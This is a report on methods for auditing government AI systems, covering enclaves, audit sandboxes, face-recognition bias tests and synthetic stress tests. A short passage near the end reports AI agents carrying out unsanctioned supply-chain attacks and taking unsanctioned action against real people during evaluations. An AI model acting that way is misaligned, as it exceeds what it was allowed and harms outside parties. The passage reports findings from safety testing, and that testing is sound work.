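A zero-knowledge audit protects the model, but the firm has to run the model itself, so it usually sees every test claim. That is tolerable if the auditor is using last year's real claims, which the city already has, but it would have made the method useless to AVERI. Homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly on encrypted inputs, could hide the test questions, but it is also slow.

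Zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computation because the software must turn every step of the model's calculation into equations and prove them all. Schnabl and colleagues cite earlier work that applied such proofs to model evaluation and call the approach "orders of magnitude slower", though they give no timings of their own and name no model size at which it stops being practical. An 8-billion-parameter language model uses each parameter about once for every token, so it performs at least 8 billion multiplications per token. The benefit model needs 60 million comparisons for the city's entire year of claims, less than a hundredth of what the language model needs for one token. Comparisons are harder to prove than multiplications, which narrows the gap but still leaves it very large. A proof covering the whole year seems realistic for the benefit model, but probably not for thousands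 of long replies from the message model.

Such a proof has the same gap as an enclave test. It shows that the committed model produced these flags, but not that the city uses that model for its live decisions. To show that, the city would have to prove those decisions against the same commitment.

### When the hardware fails

An enclave's security depends on how well its chip protects secret data. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks on enclave chips that researchers published in 2021, 2024 and 2025. Broadly, one reads patterns in encrypted memory, another interrupts the processor at chosen moments, and a third gives the processor false information about how its memory is laid out. Trask and colleagues noted in 2024 that earlier kinds of enclave had suffered a series of such flaws, and argued that fixing them had made the technology more mature. *Double Blind Evals* later claimed that a host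 who physically inspected the memory could not recover the data, but this holds only as long as nobody finds another flaw of this kind.

Chip makers can repair some flaws with new firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip. The key that signs the certificate depends on the firmware's security version, so a machine cannot report a false version, and an auditor can refuse any machine below a chosen one. This protects later audits, but not any of the message model's training data that somebody extracted before the fix.

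Schnabl and colleagues show that if the same audit is run on chips from two makers and the results agree, a reader has to trust only one of the makers to believe them. They also show that this puts the secrets in two enclaves, and a flaw in either one can leak them.

These attacks mostly help whoever controls the machine, so it matters where the enclave runs. If the benefit model's enclave ran in the city's own data centre, claimants' records would be no more exposed than they already are, while the secrecy of the auditor's questions and the vendor's trees would depend on the chip's security. If it ran on the vendor's premises, the claimants' records would be at risk. The enclave should probably run on the premises of whichever party holds the secret that would do the most harm if it leaked, which is the agency for any system with classified or personal data.

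### Auditing by prior approval

Enclaves suit tests that the auditor can specify in advance, but much of the useful work in an audit is exploratory. Teams in the auditing games could try one thing, notice something odd and then try another. If an enclave runs only code that both sides have signed, auditors have to negotiate each new test with the other side.

It also lets the audited party veto each test and learn from the requests. If the auditor asks for a test on claims from one district, the city will guess what the auditor suspects. Blacking out part of the code hides the method, but the form of the request can still reveal it.

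The two sides could approve a class of tests instead of each test. The city might let the auditor run any claims through the benefit model, up to 50,000, provided that only scores and totals leave the enclave. Because the enclave enforces the limit, the city does not have to read each new batch. The same approach could give an auditor much deeper access than AVERI had. Approved code could read the message model's hidden layers or compare its weights with the supplier's original, and release only a list of the words whose probabilities had changed most. This would reveal far less than handing over the weights. For open-ended exploration, a supervised room where a person checks what the auditor takes out would probably still work better.

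### Moving the method into government

In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), they will work on ways to evaluate AI when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, for reasons that include data protection and national security. They will use OpenMined's PySyft, the software behind both pilots, and the findings are to feed into voluntary standards. No results seem to have appeared yet. A similar agreement between the centre and Scale AI, announced in February 2025, produced its first benchmark in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. (The centre had been renamed CAISSI by then.) At that pace, the work with OpenMined would produce its first results in late 2027.

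Audits using **citizens' records** are a nearer prospect, and medicine offers a precedent. MLCommons runs MedPerf, a platform that lets hospitals test medical AI on their own patients' data without the data leaving the hospital. More recently, MedPerf's developers have evaluated encrypted medical imaging models inside a Google enclave. An audit of the benefit model would work the same way, with the city holding the data instead of the hospital.

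An enclave could also help with a problem that a secure room handles awkwardly. To check for unfair treatment by nationality, the auditor needs flags from the city and nationalities from, say, a national statistics office, and the law may forbid either body to give its records to the other. Both could send them to an enclave that matches the records, calculates the flag rates and deletes the match. For that to work with real claimants, several things would have to change:

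- Data protection authorities would have to say how the law treats such a match. Encrypted processing of personal data is still processing, so the city would need a legal basis for it, and somebody would have to answer for mistakes.
- The rules on output would have to protect individuals. An enclave will release a table showing one flagged person in a group of two unless the signed code blanks small counts or adds noise.
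- The mock records would have to be realistic. Real claims have missing dates, misspelt names and codes that nobody has used since 2011. Code that runs perfectly on tidy mock data may crash on the real thing, and since nobody can look inside to see why, the auditor has to revise it and ask for new signatures.
- A neutral body would have to host the enclave or check its certificate, so that the city does not vouch for its own machine.

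Classified networks need more than that. CAISI has some experience with them. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, and the companies often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) puts the centre's total at more than 40 evaluations. In these evaluations government staff test a company's model, so an outside examiner who wants to test the government's message model faces different obstacles.

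The first problem is attestation. In both pilots the parties checked the enclave's certificate through services run by large technology companies, but a classified network is normally cut off from the internet. Trask and colleagues say anyone can run a checking service, so the agency could run its own, but the examiner would then have to trust the agency's word about its own machine. It would be better to let the examiner bring a checking program and the chip makers' certificates into the building, and compare the software with a copy rebuilt elsewhere from public source code.

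Agencies that guard secrets generally monitor activity on their networks, but an enclave is designed to hide its activity from the host. Security staff would therefore have to accept a machine that they cannot see into. An agency would presumably want to read all the test code before it runs, so the examiner would lose some secrecy, and it might refuse hidden code altogether.

Even a mock of the message model's input would show the format of an intercepted message, and perhaps the classified list of languages. An examiner writing code against it would therefore need a clearance, or a mock with so much detail removed that much of the code would fail on real messages.

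Finally, someone has to decide whether the result may leave the enclave. An enclave can enforce a rule that only ten numbers come out, but it cannot detect whether one of them reveals a source. An official with the authority to declassify would have to review the result first, and would normally work for the agency under examination. A cleared outside reviewer could at least check that the agency released the same result the enclave signed.

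## Sandboxes for testing and audit

An enclave runs only tests that both sides have approved, but an auditor who finds something odd in the benefit model will want to try a new test right away. The auditor can do this in an audit sandbox, which holds a copy of the system, because the rules control what enters and leaves the sandbox rather than each step of the work.

Most government programmes with "sandbox" in their name are regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer tries out a new system with a regulator's guidance, usually before launch, and the regulator learns where its rules fit badly. The developer volunteers and generally runs the tests itself. A city that says its benefit model "went through a sandbox" may therefore have received good advice without anyone independent examining the model.

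### An audit sandbox for the benefit model

No government seems to have built an audit sandbox for a welfare system, so this section proposes a design. It borrows from *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Both papers are about companies that build the most advanced models, and neither tested its proposals. Several contributors to the 2026 paper have an interest in more audits because they work for organisations that assess AI models, including AVERI, which ran the enclave test on Google's model.

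The national statistics office would make a good host for the sandbox because, unlike the city and the consulting firm, it has no stake in the result, and it already knows how to guard personal records. It may also hold the nationality data that the city lacks.

On an agreed day, the city copies the live system onto the host's machine. The copy includes the trees, the threshold for flagging a claim, the code that turns a claim form into model inputs, and the exact versions of the supporting software. The host calculates a hash of the whole package, and the city and the auditor sign it. They can use the hash to confirm that nobody changes the copy during the audit, but not that the copy matches the live system. To check the match, the auditor reruns last year's 20,000 claims and compares the results with the scores the city recorded at the time. If the firm updated the model in June, the earlier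 scores will not match, and the city must also supply the older version. In case the city has rewritten its records, the auditor also checks about a hundred flags with the claimants themselves.

The host then loads the claims with their scores, flags and investigation results, and the training records. It replaces names and addresses with random numbers but keeps the district, because where investigators had looked skewed the fraud labels. It adds nationality from its own files and destroys the key that linked the two sets. The auditor brings invented claims on an encrypted drive.

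Gomez and colleagues propose two tiers of access, on the principle that each person gets the least they need. Generalist auditors read policies and governance papers on ordinary company systems, and technical evaluators examine model weights and security records in a clean room with no network connection and no way to export data. Brundage and colleagues add the option of showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. For the benefit model, that might look like this:

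| Person | Can see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Two policy auditors | The contract, impact assessment, complaints and instructions to investigators | Read-only, on ordinary computers |
| Two data analysts | Claims, scores and training records; can run any claim through the copy | Only inside the room |
| One model examiner | The trees and the code as well | Only inside the room, with a stricter agreement, once a result needs explaining |
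| Two output checkers from the statistics office | Whatever the auditors want to take out | May not comment on the findings |
| The city's liaison officer | The auditors' written questions | No account on the machine |
| The firm's engineer | The copy, while installing it | Loses access before testing starts |

The policy auditors should also interview investigators. Gomez and colleagues point out that documents show how a control is supposed to work, but only evidence such as interviews and incident records shows whether people follow it.

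Inside the room, the analysts can use any standard statistical software and write any code they like. The host disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, as in Gomez and colleagues' clean room, and scans any extra software before installing it. Gomez and colleagues also suggest limiting how long auditors have access and how many queries they can make, to prevent large-scale copying. A time limit makes sense here too, but a query limit does little to prevent copying when the answers can't leave the room.

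Gomez and colleagues want the company to log everything an evaluator does, partly to detect misuse of its intellectual property. That is reasonable when the auditors are the company's own staff, but in the benefit audit the log would reveal the auditor's suspicions to the city, as requests for enclave tests can. The host should therefore keep the logs and open them to the city or the firm only if there is good reason to suspect a leak. From the day the city signs it, the agreement should also stop the city from deleting its own records that would be needed to investigate an incident, as a company had routinely done in one of Gomez and colleagues' hypothetical examples.

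Output checkers review every table, chart and piece of code before it leaves the room. Within five working days, they decide whether it could identify a person and whether it contains anything on an agreed list of secrets. They release counts below 10 only as "fewer than 10". The list of secrets would include the trees and the inputs that fraudsters could fake. The firm will probably want to add the weight of every input, which would let it block a finding that a claimant's language raises the score. The agreement should therefore guarantee that the effect of language, nationality, age or sex can always be published.

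Estimating the price is easier than deciding who should pay. A sample audit plan in Gomez and colleagues' paper allots 100 days to reviewing one safety filter. The five auditors in the table would each need about four weeks to match that. At an assumed €1,000 a day, the total would be €100,000, or €5 for each of the year's claims. If the city pays, it shouldn't also choose the auditor or be able to withhold the fee. Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, for disclosure of financial ties, and for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on those they audit. Under one simple model, the city would pay the whole fee to the host before testing starts, and the national audit office would pick the auditor.

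Disputes will arise over access, what the checkers block, and the findings. A panel of three could settle the first two within ten days. One member would come from the data protection authority and one from the national audit office, and those two would choose the third. If the city still refuses something, the auditor should follow Gomez and colleagues' rule for missing evidence by offering only "limited assurance" and explaining how the gap affects the conclusions. For the findings, the city gets a fixed period to correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues also recommend, and can print its reply in the report, but it cannot delay publication.

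The report also needs an expiry condition, since Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of a change to the system. The benefit audit should expire when the firm retrains the model or the city moves the threshold. The host can detect either change by comparing the live system's hash with the signed one every week.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. At the top level, the auditor can rule out any deception that would matter to the result. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible for companies with the most advanced models. The benefit model is much easier to audit, because the auditor can rerun every claim and read every tree.

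### What statistics offices already do

Statistics offices have let outside researchers use confidential records about individuals for decades. The UK's Office for National Statistics developed a widely copied checklist, the Five Safes: safe projects, safe people, safe settings, safe data and safe outputs. Researchers must be trained and accredited, and a panel must approve each project. The records have no names, researchers work in a locked-down room or over a locked-down remote connection, and staff check every result before it leaves. Someone who deliberately discloses a person's details can go to prison.

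An audit sandbox could adopt almost all of this. The clean room that Gomez and colleagues describe is very similar, although they cite other precedents, such as the rooms where governments keep classified papers and the "clean teams" that handle rivals' data during mergers.

The main difference is that a statistics office has little reason to care what a researcher concludes. When the host is also the audited body, an output check can turn into a veto on embarrassing results, so the design above gives the check to someone else. Research projects also tend to be public from the start, whereas an auditor's plan is worth keeping secret until the tests are over. Output checkers know how to find a table that identifies a person but aren't trained to spot trade secrets, so they would need the written list of secrets and perhaps an engineer on call who works for neither side.

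### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

Singapore has the largest programme that brings in outside testers. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched a pilot to test applications built on large language models. They paired 17 organisations that had deployed such applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The rules required the tester to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

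Twelve of the 17 applications were for internal users, and most had a person checking the output. Participants rarely used standard benchmarks because no one had a ready-made test set for their purpose. They wrote their own tests and mostly relied on people or other language models to judge the answers. The AI Verify Foundation drew four recommendations from this. The one that bears directly on access is that testers should also look at intermediate steps, because testing only the final outputs may not be enough. This fits the auditing experiments, in which testers did better when they had more than a chat window.

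The pilot became a permanent sandbox in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026), which matches the pilot's 17 plus the latest group of 13. The latest group includes Changi General, a public hospital whose chatbot answers junior doctors' questions about clinical guidelines, as well as the Singapore Academy of Law, a statutory body, and the medical school of a publicly funded university. TechNode Global also lists the public sector among the pilot's ten industries. None of the latest 13 applications decides anyone's benefits, taxes or visa.

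The terms of AI Verify Foundation's programme differ greatly from those of an audit sandbox. Its *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* explains that testing takes place in the deployer's or the tester's own environment, because the programme does not provide one. The deployer and tester keep the test results confidential but publish a case study in a set format, covering the method and practical difficulties. Regulators may observe unless a participant objects. Results go to a regulator only if the deployer or the tester asks for this and the regulator agrees. A tester could therefore ask to report a serious fault, though the rules don't specify what happens if the deployer objects.

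Deployers and testers also choose each other. They are introduced, hold commercial discussions, and have three months to test and write the case study. Some testers work for free in the hope of winning a customer, and the organisers are working on partial funding for deployers who have to pay. An outside firm hoping for a contract from the organisation it is testing is not very independent.

### The UK's AI Airlock

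The AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox for medical AI, run by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Its first round received 40 applications and admitted five products, four of which completed the programme, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The second round, from April 2025 to March 2026, admitted seven of 51 applications. Three went through virtual and real-world testing, and the other four took part in expert workshops. "Real-world" here means the product runs in its intended setting on past or invented data, without affecting any patient.

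Several of the tests produced useful numbers:

- The company AutoMedica put 436 medical questions to its assistant, which looks up answers in official clinical guidelines. It made up nothing, while a baseline model without the lookup did so 23 times. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.7%.
- Newton's Tree tried out a monitoring dashboard on 180 reports at two hospital sites. At one site, it found that clinicians were relying too heavily on the AI, partly because of tiredness and time pressure.
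- Tortus tested a tool that writes up medical consultations. Without active guardrails, about 39% of real-world notes contained material outside the tool's intended purpose, and with them about 20%, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

The same report says that one of Tortus's two safety mechanisms, designed to stop users manipulating the tool, worked well in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, where nobody was trying to manipulate the tool. The drop from 39% to 20% presumably came from the other mechanism, which removes invented content, though the report does not separate their effects. This result and the one from Newton's Tree suggest that audit sandboxes can also miss what happens in real use. An auditor with a frozen copy of the benefit model could see which claims it flags, but not whether tired investigators treat a flag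 as proof of fraud.

One of the 12 admitted products, NHS England's tool for summarising patients' hospital stays at discharge, came from government. Probably no independent auditor tested any of the products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* states that the regulator advised on methods, but that the candidates did all the virtual and real-world testing, and the analysis, themselves. An outside research agency, Woodnewton, evaluated the second round, but it assessed how well the programme worked for those involved, not how safe the products were.

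### The EU's sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the compromise on the Digital Omnibus that the EU's legislators reached in May 2026 moved it to 2 August 2027. Spain started early and selected 12 high-risk systems for a trial in 2025.

The city could apply if it were developing a new benefit model under its own name. It would agree a plan with the national authority, then develop and test the model under supervision for a limited time. If it followed the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it would not face administrative fines for breaches of the Act, though it would still be liable for harm to claimants. Article 59 would let it reuse personal data collected for other purposes if the aim was a substantial public interest, such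 as better public services. The city would have to keep the data in an isolated environment under its own control, keep logs, and delete the data afterwards.

At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results, which supervisors and certification bodies must take "positively into account". The public can read it only if both the developer and the authority agree. Authorities may involve outside organisations, but Article 57 does not give independent auditors the right to take part or to publish.

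### Who takes part and who sets the terms

| | Singapore | UK AI Airlock | EU, Article 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted so far | 30 applications | 12 products out of 91 applications; 11 finished | 12 systems in Spain's early trial |
| Public bodies | At least three in the latest group | One | Eligible if they develop their own system |
| Who runs the tests | An outside firm that the deployer agreed to | The developer | The developer, under supervision |
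| What the public sees | A case study without the test results | The developers' case studies and the regulator's summary | An exit report, if both sides agree |
| Can an outside examiner publish adverse findings? | Not under the standard terms | There is no outside examiner | The Act gives no such right |

Organisations that apply to a sandbox are likely to be fairly confident in their system. A city that suspects its benefit model is unfair has good reason not to apply, so we can learn very little from sandbox results about how often government systems fail. Organisers then select among the applicants. The MHRA chose its second group to fit three regulatory questions, and Singapore admits only applications from which the organisers would learn something new.

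The organisers deal with this mainly by claiming less. The MHRA says that selection for the Airlock isn't regulatory approval, and that the aim is to find gaps in its guidance. The AI Verify Foundation says that its sandbox doesn't give regulatory approval either, and that its goals include informing test standards and helping a testing market grow. Varied volunteers are good enough for those purposes. But the foundation also offers participants a chance to showcase their effort and tells them that testing builds trust in their application. A test whose result is secret seems to give readers no reason to trust the application more.

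Control over the terms is the more serious problem. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses their private information, and all three programmes have written some version of this influence into their rules. Singapore has responded by focusing on testers' competence. Its new accreditation scheme, due to start in the third quarter of 2026, will recognise firms that meet a technical standard. This should screen out incompetent testers, but would not by itself allow competent ones to publish their findings.

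There is a decent argument for discretion, though. Woodnewton found that participants valued the Airlock as a trusted space for open discussion, and Tortus's results suggest that this openness is real. The company let its regulator publish that its product had gone outside its purpose in two out of five notes. It might have resisted an uninvited auditor's request for the same figure.

The argument is weaker for a benefit model, because claimants who distrust the software can't take their claim to another city. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public procurement. A city could go further and require the consulting firm to accept an audit sandbox, including the right to publish, as a condition of purchase. The firm would then have to agree before anyone knows what the auditor will find.

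## Tests on withheld and synthetic data

In an audit sandbox, the auditor works with the real claims. Two other methods expose the records less. A tester who already holds suitable records can run the vendor's software on them without showing the vendor the records. A tester can also invent the data, so that nobody needs to see a real record. Face recognition is the best-developed example of testing on withheld data, because the US government has tested vendors' software this way for years.

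### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST holds millions of photographs that other agencies took for visas, border checks and arrests. A vendor compiles its program to a standard interface and sends it to NIST without the source code. NIST staff then run it on their own computers.

1. The program turns each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face.
2. It compares two templates and returns a similarity score.
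3. NIST knows who is in each photograph, so it can count the mistakes at a given threshold. A false negative occurs when two photographs of the same person score below the threshold, and a false positive when photographs of two different people score at or above it.
4. In a search test, the program compares one photograph with a gallery of millions and returns the likeliest candidates.

The main dataset in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) contained 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. Vendors submit their programs to NIST and receive error rates but no photographs. They must trust NIST not to reverse-engineer the programs, whereas in a double-blind evaluation the hardware prevents the evaluator from doing so.

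Withheld data works well for testing face recognition partly because the right answer is rarely in doubt. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), one of the NIST scientists who run the tests, traces some apparent false positives to twins and to people enrolled under two identities. Such cases are a small problem compared with deciding who has committed benefit fraud.

### Differences between groups

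In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. They used the same match threshold for everyone, as most real systems do. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least common for Eastern European ones. Several algorithms from China reversed this pattern and had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training photographs matter. Some of the most accurate search programs showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

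The software has improved a great deal since then. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery of 12 million other people, and ten algorithms found him from photographs that included a full profile taken in 2014. But large differences between groups remain. In an example he highlights in his talk, with the search threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.2%, the rate was 1 in 16 for East Asian women, about 80 times the rate of about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.

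Searching a large gallery makes such differences worse. Suppose that $f$ is the chance that photographs of two strangers match. The chance that a search of $N$ strangers returns at least one false candidate is then

$$F = 1-(1-f)^N$$

If $f$ is 1 in 100 million and the gallery holds 12 million people, $F$ is about 11%. For a group whose $f$ is ten times higher, $F$ is about 70% if everyone in the gallery belongs to that group. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, some programs don't search by making $N$ separate comparisons, so this formula doesn't apply to them and only a separate search test can measure the effect.

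Grother says the tests are not meant for certification or procurement, among other uses, but vendors still advertise their results. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French company, announced in August that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's latest search benchmark. An agency that buys the algorithm because of such an announcement knows how it performs on NIST's photographs, but not necessarily on its own. In 2019, Grother and colleagues advised system owners to test the algorithm they use on their own images, and the British police have since done something close to that.

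### Tests of British police systems

London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from NIST's results that their algorithm performed well, according to the police briefing *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*. They asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test how it performed in police use.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has since tested the software that searches the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), covers version 5.5 of a program from the company Cognitec. NPL placed photographs of 401 volunteers from actors' agencies and the police cadets among about 180,000 real custody pictures, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people.

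With no threshold, the program put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. NPL also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs it had left out of the gallery, so any candidate scoring above the threshold was a mistake.

| Threshold | Right person found | False candidate, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
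| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

A threshold of 0.9 removes the false candidates but misses 8% of the correct ones, with miss rates of 13% for Black people and 2% for Asian people. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully lobbied to keep the biased version after complaining that a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects.

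The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) made the findings public on 4 December 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy head of the data protection regulator wrote that her office had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The regulator had strong powers to demand documents, but nobody had told it that there were findings to request.

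The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias and had asked the police inspectorate to review the use of face recognition, according to Eastern Eye. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new algorithm, from Idemia, made no mistakes on the same photographs at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 (its scores use a different scale). At a stricter threshold of 7,727, it found the right person for 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women, so the error-free result depends on the police keeping the threshold in the right range.

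A perfect score may also mean the test was too easy. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, while police often search with worse images. NPL's zero false positives at a threshold of 0.9 came from nearly 4,000 searches, but only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. Because several photographs of one person are not independent tests, the rule of three should probably use the 60 women, which gives an upper limit of 5% on their false positive rate.

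National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used a more realistic design. NPL ran the new software on 2022 recordings of the same volunteers walking past police cameras in real crowds. At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers who were on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 18,000 people, it raised one false alert per 5,700 passers-by. NPL judged it equitable at 55 but not at 50. At 55, even with a watchlist of 180,000, only three volunteers triggered false alerts, too few to show any difference between groups. NPL therefore presumed equal treatment unless the data showed otherwise, an approach that Cen and Alur warn rewards small samples. The recordings were also all made on bright, sunny days.

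NPL estimates that the false alert rate grows in proportion to the size of the watchlist, as long as the rate is small. The Police National Database is about 100 times larger than the test gallery. If the same scaling held for Cognitec's program, its 0.2% false candidate rate at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20%. This is only a rough guide, since the real database doesn't have equal numbers from each group.

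A test like this applies only to the version of the software tested. According to the trade site Biometric Update, the police were using version 5.5 when the vendor had already reached 5.9, which the vendor claims has much less bias. The tests also cover only the list of candidates, not an officer's later decision about whom to arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match.

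### A stress test for the benefit model

The city has no equivalent of NIST's labelled photographs for testing the benefit model, because it knows the truth only about the claims it investigated, and it never chose those at random. To build a fair withheld set, the city would have to investigate a random sample of perhaps 1,000 claims, which would take up a year of its investigators' time. The auditor can instead write synthetic claims in a week or two.

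One of the test's four parts is a set of **matched pairs** that differ only in the claimant's language, as in the earlier test of 3,000 claims. Suppose that this time changing the language adds a flag in 40 of the 3,000 pairs and removes a flag in 10 others. The net effect is 1 percentage point, with a 95% margin of about half a point, because each claim serves as its own comparison. With two separate groups of 3,000 claimants each, the margin would be 1.5 points, too wide to detect the effect. The auditor must also avoid creating impossible claimants. If the pair differs in age, for example, a claimant who becomes 19 can't keep a 17-year-old daughter.

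Some kinds of household rarely appear in a year of real claims, so the auditor writes synthetic claims for them, such as grandparents raising grandchildren, couples in separate care homes and families with no fixed address. The auditor then compares their scores with those of ordinary households on the same income. Fifty different unusual families suggested by caseworkers are more useful than several hundred variations of one.

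To test how the model handles missing records, the auditor deletes fields from complete claims, first one at a time and then in realistic combinations. For example, new arrivals often lack a previous address, a tax number and a payslip all at once. If the model's code turns a blank income into zero, someone who has just started a job could appear to be hiding earnings.

A **surge** tests the whole process. The city normally gets about 400 claims a week and flags about 40, and its investigators can visit 20. When a big employer closes, 2,000 claims might arrive in one week. The auditor replays such a week and checks whether the software drops or delays any claims. Even if it handles every claim on time, it flags 200 and investigators can still visit only 20. The people flagged also have little in common with last year's claimants, whose claims the city used to set its threshold.

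If the auditor sends the claims through the city's interface, the vendor may keep a copy, so a sensible auditor holds back half of the claims for the next audit.

### What invented claims must preserve

For the first three parts, the auditor can write claims by hand from the application form and the benefit rules. Questions about whole groups need more, usually a generator, a program that learns the patterns in real claims and produces new ones with similar patterns. To be useful, its output has to preserve:

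- the rules, such as who can live in a two-room flat with a housing subsidy;
- the mess, including misspelt names and out-of-date codes;
- the rare cases, in known proportions, so that the auditor can produce extra ones and adjust for it later;
- the links between one field and another, which are the easiest to lose and matter most for finding bias.

Suppose the benefit model does not use language as an input, but flags 20% of claims from the harbour district and 5% from elsewhere. If 60% of foreign-language claimants and 10% of native speakers live in the harbour district, the model flags 14% of foreign-language claimants and 6.5% of native speakers. A generator that picks language and district separately would give both groups the same mix of addresses, and the 7.5-point gap would disappear from the synthetic data. Matched pairs that differ only in language would not reveal the gap either,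 because the model ignores language. The generator would also copy the city's skewed fraud labels, so a model trained on those labels would look more accurate on the synthetic claims than it is.

A generator that fits the real claims too closely can leak personal data. If the city has only one family of nine with two sets of twins, the generator may produce a near-copy of their claim that includes their real rent and illnesses. Deleting synthetic claims that are too similar to real ones removes the obvious copies. But an outsider who already knows a family's details may still be able to work out that the family claimed benefits, because generators tend to produce more claims like the ones they learned from.

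Differential privacy can limit this, but if the generator learned from counts protected at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise would obscure a group of 40 households. It would be better to use handwritten claims for the stress test and measure gaps between groups on the real claims in a secure room. A fitted generator is most useful for letting auditors write and debug their code before they enter the room.

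### Trials with invented scenarios

Testers of chatbots invent conversations rather than forms. The US Defense Department tried this in a pilot on military medicine that it announced in January 2025. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran the exercise for the department's AI office. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three popular language models in two roles, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, according to DefenseScoop (2025). They were red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make the systems fail. The pilot found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025).

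That is about four findings per participant, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many conversations they tried. Some findings may also describe the same fault. The exercise followed one in spring 2024 that paid people for the faults they found, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. The department planned to turn the new findings into reusable test sets, according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. Those test sets could be used to measure failure rates and compare models.

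*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST pilot that tested seven applications from five organisations in three invented scenarios (TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder). Each scenario had three levels: tests of the model's basic abilities, red-teaming, and field tests in which people used the application normally. Reviewers labelled the conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires. With only seven applications, the pilot was mainly a trial of the procedure. Combining the levels is useful because red-teamers look for the worst behaviour and field testers find out how often ordinary users encounter it.

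The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, simulated a working environment for an AI agent, a model that takes actions by itself. Its evaluation of 28 September 2026 found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra conducted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they install.)

A sealed simulation is the only responsible way to measure this behaviour. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

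### Whether the results hold outside the test

Few studies seem to have run the same government system on synthetic and real cases and compared the results. The evidence that does exist gives reason for caution:

- Tortus's safeguard against manipulation, tested in the UK's AI Airlock, had a significant effect only in the virtual tests.
- In the 2019 NIST study, even two sets of real photographs disagreed. White people and African Americans had the fewest false negatives in police mugshots, but in poorer border photographs the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean.
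- The mix of cases can matter more than the software. In NPL's test of Cognitec's program at a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates and White men 4%, when searches were spread evenly across groups. After NPL reweighted the searches to match police arrests, the shares were 9% and 29%.
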